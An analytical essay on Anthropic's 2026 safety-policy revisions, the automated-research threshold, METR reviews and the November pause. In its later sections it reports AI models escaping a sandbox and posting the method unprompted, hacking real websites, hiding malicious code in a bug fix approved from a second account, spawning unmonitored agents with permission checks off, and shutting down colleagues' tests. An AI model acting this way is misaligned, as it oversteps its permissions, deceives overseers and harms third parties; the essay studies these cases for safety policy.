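The promise to pause had been the policy's best-known feature, and critics focused on its removal. GovAI noted that Anthropic had deleted its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also saw the biggest change as the move away from implied commitments to pause.

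Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it considered reasonable. He also objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. This objection applies even if the new policy is better, since people who joined the company or argued against stricter regulation because of Anthropic's promise to stop could still feel misled.

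Anthropic could reply that the policy had always allowed revision and had included an exception in case competitors acted recklessly. GovAI agreed that the commitment had been conditional, but said that many people had understood it as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company is free to do that, so the addition did not replace the promise.

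GovAI's view changed as it studied the new version. Its first reaction was rather negative, mainly because it thought Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. Breaking that public commitment would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act together. GovAI did not expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then defended a release.

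The central disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning is over how governments and other developers would respond to a pause. If a pause would alarm them, it could help to solve the collective action problem, and giving up the threat of one is a serious loss. If they would ignore it, the main effect would be that Anthropic lost its position. The ambiguous biology results make it more likely that they would ignore a pause, because Anthropic would have to stop without being able to show that its model was dangerous. Clearer evidence, such as a model caught in serious sabotage, would strengthen the case for a pause.

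GovAI viewed the change more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused development, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause. It also welcomed the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

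GovAI still criticized the policy for letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its public reports. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI feared that some would weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency. It also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

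Anthropic went further on two of these points in September 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower race towards superintelligence and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

The argument about the pause resumed in October, after the leak of a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine actions that made him doubt the company's intentions. One was that Anthropic had removed its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied publicly on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes and reproduces the reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters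 better but defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei based his wider defence on what he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, which is also why he would not want it to stop alone. But companies that copy Anthropic's example may also copy its retreat from the pause.

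Amodei also listed decisions that had made AI safer but hurt Anthropic's business. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

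The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model when no rule requires it, since version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks. But Anthropic delayed only the general release, whereas the old promise also covered training. Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors, so it could wait without falling behind. The old promise mattered most for a close race, and the delay does not show what Anthropic would do in one.

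## The automated-research threshold is rewritten and then met, April to December 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions rewrote the threshold for automated research. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the newest on the company's policy page in mid-November. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

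### How the wording changed

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this was ambiguous, since AI might double the pace at which models improve or only double what each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the overall pace at which models' capabilities improve. It called the change a clarification on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

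The two readings differ greatly. In the November 2025 staff survey, half the participants thought Claude Opus 4.5 had at least doubled their productivity. If doubled productivity had been enough, Anthropic could arguably have met the threshold before it wrote version 3.0.

A harder case came up later, in which AI tools might make progress much faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stayed the same or even fell. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, a shortage of chips and good ideas would now slow it to threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since threefold growth would take two years to multiply compute by nine, but no faster than before.

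This case does not cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the two forces might keep offsetting each other, so that progress would continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster and faster. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

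The exclusion makes sense for a threshold about runaway acceleration. But a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research, which creates opportunities for sabotage. If the chip shortage then ended, growth could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year with little warning. Anthropic can count expected as well as observed progress, so it could act before the jump, but only if it saw the jump coming.

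Under the current wording, Anthropic has to conclude three things about the pace of progress:

- it observes or expects progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or general productivity;
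- a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Progress has to double against both baselines, so the higher one sets the threshold. For example, if the fastest earlier rate was ninefold a year and Anthropic would now expect only fourfold without AI, growth has to reach 81-fold (9 × 9) a year, not 16-fold. The policy gives no figure for either baseline. In 2024, Anthropic had published an average for 2018–2024, from which anyone could calculate the threshold of about 1,000-fold growth. Only Anthropic has the data to estimate the new baseline for progress without AI.

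### From 9 times to 81 times

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. If training computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when that much growth happens in one year.

As under the 2024 threshold, work on algorithms has to go much more than twice as fast if nothing else speeds up:

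| | Computation | Algorithms | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Work on algorithms goes twice as fast | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| Work on algorithms goes three times as fast | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimated that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup was uncertain. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If their labour and the computation for experiments matter equally, and the computation stays fixed, effective labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

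Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra estimated that after several months of this, labour would have to increase about tenfold, though she called the figure very uncertain. She meant that each researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day, which is more than nine extra colleagues would usually add, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

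Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from using internal models, close to her figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because her result depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to computation. Tripling algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour if the two matter equally, about 5 times if labour matters twice as much as computation, and 27 times if it matters half as much.

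### Replacing the whole research staff

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can also meet the threshold without any doubling of progress if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The policy defines this as "within a factor of 5", so if those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for up to $5 billion a year would count. The changelog does not record when Anthropic added this route.

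In October 2024, the threshold compared a model with one entry-level researcher working remotely. The new comparison also includes the people who choose what to study, recognize when a whole line of work is failing, and train junior researchers. A model could do an entry-level job perfectly well and still fall far short of the new threshold.

The old wording left open whether cost mattered. The new limit settles this, since a model that does a job for a hundred times the salary has hardly automated it in practice. But the word "entire" is strict enough that Anthropic could hand nine-tenths of its research to models without crossing the threshold by this route. It would then cross only if progress had doubled.

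### Oversight and novel weapons

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The damage now has to be only comparable to that of COVID-19, and the model must be able to stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

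This is easier to apply, because testers can at least ask what a specialist would contribute and whether the model contributes as much, but it is also narrower. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz thought it a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring every other one. For instance, a model that made trial and error much cheaper might be dangerous without replacing a specialist.

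By November, Anthropic had not placed a released model above this threshold. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

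Anthropic loosened one internal check in version 3.4, which requires it to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It argued that some information relevant to risk is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely. That may be true, but the policy also relies on employees who read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

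### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July, one week after the revised threshold took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

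Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) found that the company was noticeably less confident in the rating than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated.

The report also revealed Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally. On a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. He suspected that Anthropic had built it mainly for internal tasks. If so, the index could miss the most relevant progress, because the threshold counts improvement in overall capabilities, which could be much slower than improvement in a company's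 research models.

METR had access to a private version of the report. In February, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion in the equivalent section of the first Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

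The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had described its own figures. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote privately that the speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

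The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. Most readers would take "not yet" to mean a comfortable gap, and the estimate was too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The cause of the speedup was also uncertain. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes Anthropic as fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 acceleration, but as seeing its models as a key reason the faster pace had continued. He also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

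Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its ASL-3 filters that it had not noticed at the time, and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a large review that it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. That makes it harder to trust a company to notice quickly when automated research goes wrong.

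On 1 September, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. It wrote that the model remained well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The comparison with researchers is relevant to the replacement route. The claim about trends is less reassuring, because if the current trend is already nearly twice as fast as the old one, a model that follows it confirms the acceleration.

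### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published a broader study on the same day as its review. A small team had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

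Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate of the speedup as about 1.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the size of the speedup is a bigger obstacle to meeting the threshold than AI's share of it.

That size ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which analysis to use, because "the pace of AI progress" and the fastest rate "we've observed" could refer to progress at Anthropic or across the field. Anthropic is close to the threshold if only its own models are counted, but well short of it if other companies' models are included.

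Outsiders can't resolve this from the published evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate reason for redacting it. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

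Cotra argued on 6 November, without having seen the unredacted study, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She thought METR had found the required doubling and good reason to think that AI was largely responsible for sustaining it. Her view does not contradict that of the researchers who leaned the other way about July, because she was considering the pace up to October. The evidence is consistent with her conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the estimate of 1.9 has such a wide range that the true figure could easily be below two.

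### The November filings

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold when it published a prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to investors when it sells shares. The first version, dated 26 October, presented faster research as central to the company's prospects. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic was offering investors the same development that its safety policy treats as a danger.

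Its statements about the threshold changed within about two weeks. The quotations from the filings and the system card are as Zinner gives them:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards |
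| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and said that it was still assessing the data and the implications.

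The system card and the filing are compatible. The card covers one finished model, and Anthropic also thought that model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers. The filing covers the company's rate of progress, and version 3.4 lets Anthropic count an expected doubling. Suppose that progress is now 1.8 times the old rate and that Anthropic expects its next two models to bring it to 2.2. The company would then have met the threshold even though no existing model had crossed it.

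Anthropic can act on expectations before a doubling appears in its measurements, as it could with the projected growth in the 2024 threshold. But outsiders can't examine an expectation as they can a test result. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models. He also found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed the safety documents but not the share offering would have missed it.

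Mowshowitz objected to the system card the day after the second amendment, under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He pointed to METR's estimate, published days before the card. The estimate was about the company's pace and does not show that Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold. But he had reason to complain about the impression the card gave. In it, Anthropic promised more information soon about "overall trends in acceleration", and a day later it told investors that it had met the threshold because of those trends.

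### What crossing the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its own plan is still to do security research, keep complete records of AI development, test alignment, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and produce externally reviewed Risk Reports. The alignment tests should include studies of the model's internal workings and deliberate attempts to fool the tests. To improve the attacks, Anthropic wants an internal team that is better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined.

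Some of this work was under way well before November. For example, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The policy sets no deadline for the work except for the regular Risk Reports, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

The rules for outside review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and together they must see the whole report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its reasoning or redactions.

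However, it is unclear whether the November determination makes such a review compulsory. The detailed rules require one only when a report with important omissions covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's determination that it has met the threshold rests on its expectations, and its system card does not place even Mythos 5.2 above it. Read literally, the rules might not require a review until a particular model crosses the threshold. The company's plan mentions outside review, but a footnote describes the plan as an overview that adds nothing to the detailed rules. METR reviewed the August report anyway, so Anthropic may well arrange another review, but it should correct the wording.

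Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, but it can continue without meeting them. It recommends very high standards of proof because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind a developer's risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. This concern already applies, since Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

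### The pause of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for American legislation on frontier AI. He proposed requirements for risk assessment, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside companies. He also wanted a slower pace at the frontier and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the danger that the automated-research threshold is meant to detect.

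Anthropic took some steps by itself. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pre-training, the main stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

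He has a point about the length. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, six weeks now bring about as much progress as three months did at the old pace. But six weeks is a short time to build safeguards, since Anthropic once expected to need years to plan security against states.

Under the policy, meeting the threshold did not make the pause mandatory. Only the two commitments about competitors in Appendix A could have required a delay. The November determination arguably means that Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, but it does not show that the company is clearly ahead or that its rivals have strong protections. Amodei called the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and did not present them as obligations under either commitment.

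Version 3.4 states that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases that the commitments do not cover. The November delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic meant this. Unlike the earlier delay of the first Mythos models, it also covered training.

In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it slowed down alone, at least briefly. Amodei still wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He cited the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

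*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The company's newly listed shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect a delay of this length to seriously harm the business. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a long and expensive one. Version 3.4 contains no conditions for ending a voluntary pause, so Anthropic can decide when to resume.

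## The 2023 description of ASL-4 applied to the models of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model would be at ASL-4 if it met at least one of three criteria, on misuse, replication and AI research. Anthropic never made this guess a rule, so it could not have violated it with the models of 2026. But the guess is the fullest general description of a higher level that Anthropic published. Applying it to Claude Mythos Preview and its successors shows what a general trigger might have caught. These models probably meet the research criterion and arguably meet the misuse criterion, but nobody has shown that they meet the replication criterion.

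### Misuse

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

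Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak security and no active defenders, and the model failed on another simulation involving industrial systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

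Whether this meets the misuse criterion depends on whether the criterion is about what models can do or what attackers have done. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that AI models would "have become" the main source of national security risk in a major field, which suggests actual attacks. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. It argues that AI helps attackers throughout an operation, letting them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not what share of serious attacks depends on it.

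Readers who focus on capability would apply the criterion sooner. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic warned of potentially severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. This reading makes the criterion more useful as a warning, but it requires guessing how well defenders would do with the same tool. Even Anthropic's statement that AI could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws falls just short of the 2023 summary's standard of beating the best humans in some areas.

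Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, as Claude Fable 5. Its filters detect requests related to cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

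The 2023 policy also suggested an alternative test, which was whether a model could cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the models of 2026 meet it. In biology, the most relevant field, people with PhDs tried to devise catastrophic scenarios in a trial of Mythos Preview, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. By June, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so Fable 5 diverts most requests about biology and chemistry.

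### Cyber operations after October 2024

From October 2024 until February 2026, the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation. In version 2.2, Anthropic gave examples such as finding new chains of flaws and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. It planned to settle on a threshold in a later version and hoped to publish updates about every six months.

Anthropic never added the threshold, and it dropped the passage in version 3.0. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. There is no evidence that either decision influenced the other. Six weeks later, the company withheld the model largely because of its cyber skills, and it wrote in a footnote to the system card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic has revised the policy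 three times since then without adding a cyber threshold.

In 2025 Anthropic explained the gap by doubting that a single cyberattack could be catastrophic. Whether cyberattacks meet the 2023 definition of catastrophe depends on whether their damage is counted separately or together. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 40%, the extra damage would be $200 billion a year, which fits the definition's "hundreds of billions of dollars". But Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the definition that it had in mind events of that size, which would exclude thousands of smaller attacks.

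For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a separate framework that treats $1 billion of financial damage, or more than 50 deaths in a single incident, as catastrophic. A cyberattack could easily meet that definition without meeting the much narrower one in the current safety policy.

Anthropic's August Risk Report has no chapter or rating for cyber risk, but ai.rud.is found that cyber accounted for more of the report's changes than any other subject. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models mainly because models attacked real targets online during tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he thought it odd to leave them out.

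Without a threshold, the policy sets no condition for loosening Anthropic's cyber protections. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access, with fewer blocks, to security professionals who qualify. It had said in 2025 that it would consider this kind of tiered access, and defenders need capable tools. But outsiders have no standard set beforehand by which to judge the decision.

### Replication

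Recent tests and incidents give evidence about parts of the replication criterion, such as escaping control and gathering resources.

In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the open internet and sent the researcher an email. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

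Anthropic pointed out that the model had not shown that it could reach its own weights, which it would need to operate independently of the company. This is the most important gap in the evidence. An agent can spread without its weights if it finds keys that let it call the model over the internet, as in the worm task from the 2023 policy. Early versions of Mythos Preview found such keys by searching a computer's memory. But Anthropic can cancel keys, so an agent that relies on them would be much easier to stop than a model with its own copy of the weights.

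The AI Security Institute found stronger evidence of resourcefulness in July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten runs, and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted cyber defenders, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model picked the wrong target, registered accounts through an anonymity network, and offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to approve the change.

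Less is public about whether models can get money. The office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic how one of its models had tried to get money and how close it had come to succeeding. In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered.

A model would also have to go unnoticed to survive for long. Anthropic disclosed that an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of sensitive machines. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off. Monitoring did not cover these agents, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. The agents were not trying to survive, but less destructive ones might have run for longer.

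Anthropic argued in its August report that it would probably detect an attempted escape and limit the damage. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He also saw no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model at the time, would do little harm.

A strict reader would say that no model has met this criterion, because no published evidence shows that one can survive "indefinitely". A more cautious reader might say that a model will already have escaped by the time the evidence is unambiguous. Both would probably agree that these models exceed the 2023 autonomy condition for ASL-3, which required only early signs of replication on tasks of two to eight hours.

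### AI research

A model meets the 2023 research criterion if its weights would be "a massive boost" to a malicious AI development program. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and in November the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. A hostile program with fewer chips for experiments might gain less than Anthropic does.

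Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, are more direct evidence that stolen weights would help an attacker. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the transcripts noticeably improve a model at dangerous tasks, such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. To test its defences, Anthropic trained models on Claude's transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Someone who stole the weights could avoid these defences, produce unlimited transcripts and also retrain the stolen model. If transcripts alone are worth protecting, the weights would surely be a large boost.

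The 2023 text gives the example of a program that becomes much more likely to build a system meeting another ASL-4 criterion. This example strengthens the case, because if Mythos 5 meets the misuse criterion, anyone who steals it immediately has such a system.

The 2023 policy left other advanced AI systems out of the baseline for every safety level. On the old wording, the Claude models therefore probably meet the research criterion, even if thieves don't need them because similar models are available elsewhere. ai.rud.is, for example, considers GLM 5.3, a rival model, equally capable and says such models "roam free".

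### The safeguards the old sketch would have required

In the 2023 sketch, a model that met any one criterion would have needed every ASL-4 safeguard. The table compares four of them with Anthropic's position in August 2026.

| Safeguard sketched in 2023 | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights prohibitively costly for states, even with help from employees | Security aimed at criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack |
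| Automatic checks on all use, with alarms that trigger a shutdown | Full coverage for one category of internal traffic, and samples from 25% down to 0.02% for the rest |
| An affirmative case that models will not undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe | A detailed argument that the risk is low, parts of which Mowshowitz disputes |
| External audits of these measures | A METR review of the section on automated research, and three weeks of attacks on the monitoring system by a METR employee |

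Anthropic would have fallen short of the 2023 description of ASL-4 on security and monitoring. It acknowledged that it could not stop the most capable states and said that no other leading developer could either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checked only 0.2% of the traffic in which all the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating happened.

The old policy might not have stopped Anthropic, because the company always intended to replace its sketch of ASL-4 before having to follow it, and might have written easier requirements. But it would still have had to explain why it no longer considered security that could withstand attacks by states necessary for a model it thought too dangerous to release.

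### Dangers without a threshold

The best argument for general levels is that they can cover dangers nobody has listed. Cyber operations support a narrower version of this argument, because Anthropic had listed them but could not decide where to set the threshold. The broad 2023 condition about catastrophic misuse would still have required safeguards against cyberattacks.

During the training of Mythos Preview, early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. A general judgement prompted this review, which no named threshold required. The model passed the review, which came at the right time but missed a problem. Early versions later took reckless actions, such as shutting down colleagues' tests, and Anthropic admitted that it had not known how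 risky they were when it first put them to use.

A short list of dangers can also narrow a developer's search. In its August report, Anthropic considered eight ways in which misaligned models might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of their successors. Mowshowitz argued that dealing with eight listed dangers provides little evidence about the others, unless the eight are like a held-out test set, which nobody has specifically prepared for. He also thought Anthropic paid too little attention to harm that models cause incidentally while pursuing some other aim. He said most of the harm in recent failures at OpenAI was of this kind.

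General measures can also miss a danger if dangerous abilities don't rise together. Evan Hubinger expected in 2023 that they would, which would let a developer watch a single overall score. The hacking skills of Mythos Preview fit his expectation, since Anthropic attributes them to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. But Mythos Preview did worse than two less capable models on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Model 2 is also evidence against his view, since its gains were much larger in research than on Anthropic's general index.

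The current policy still has one general trigger. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a risk analysis. The company could attach stronger measures to this trigger, such as restricting access to the model until it has been tested for every major type of misuse, including cyberattacks.

### One set of safeguards or several

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the advantage of separate safeguards. They are the same underlying model. The public gets it with all the filters, while vetted cyber defenders can use it without the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology filters and keep the cyber ones. This is sensible, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need a model's hacking abilities. The 2023 policy allowed similar access for vetted users, but only "in limited cases".

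Security is harder to divide in this way. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, but its security standard still did not cover determined attacks by states. A state that stole the weights would get the hacking ability without any filters. The old approach was better here, because a model that reached ASL-4 through its cyber skills would automatically have needed stronger security.

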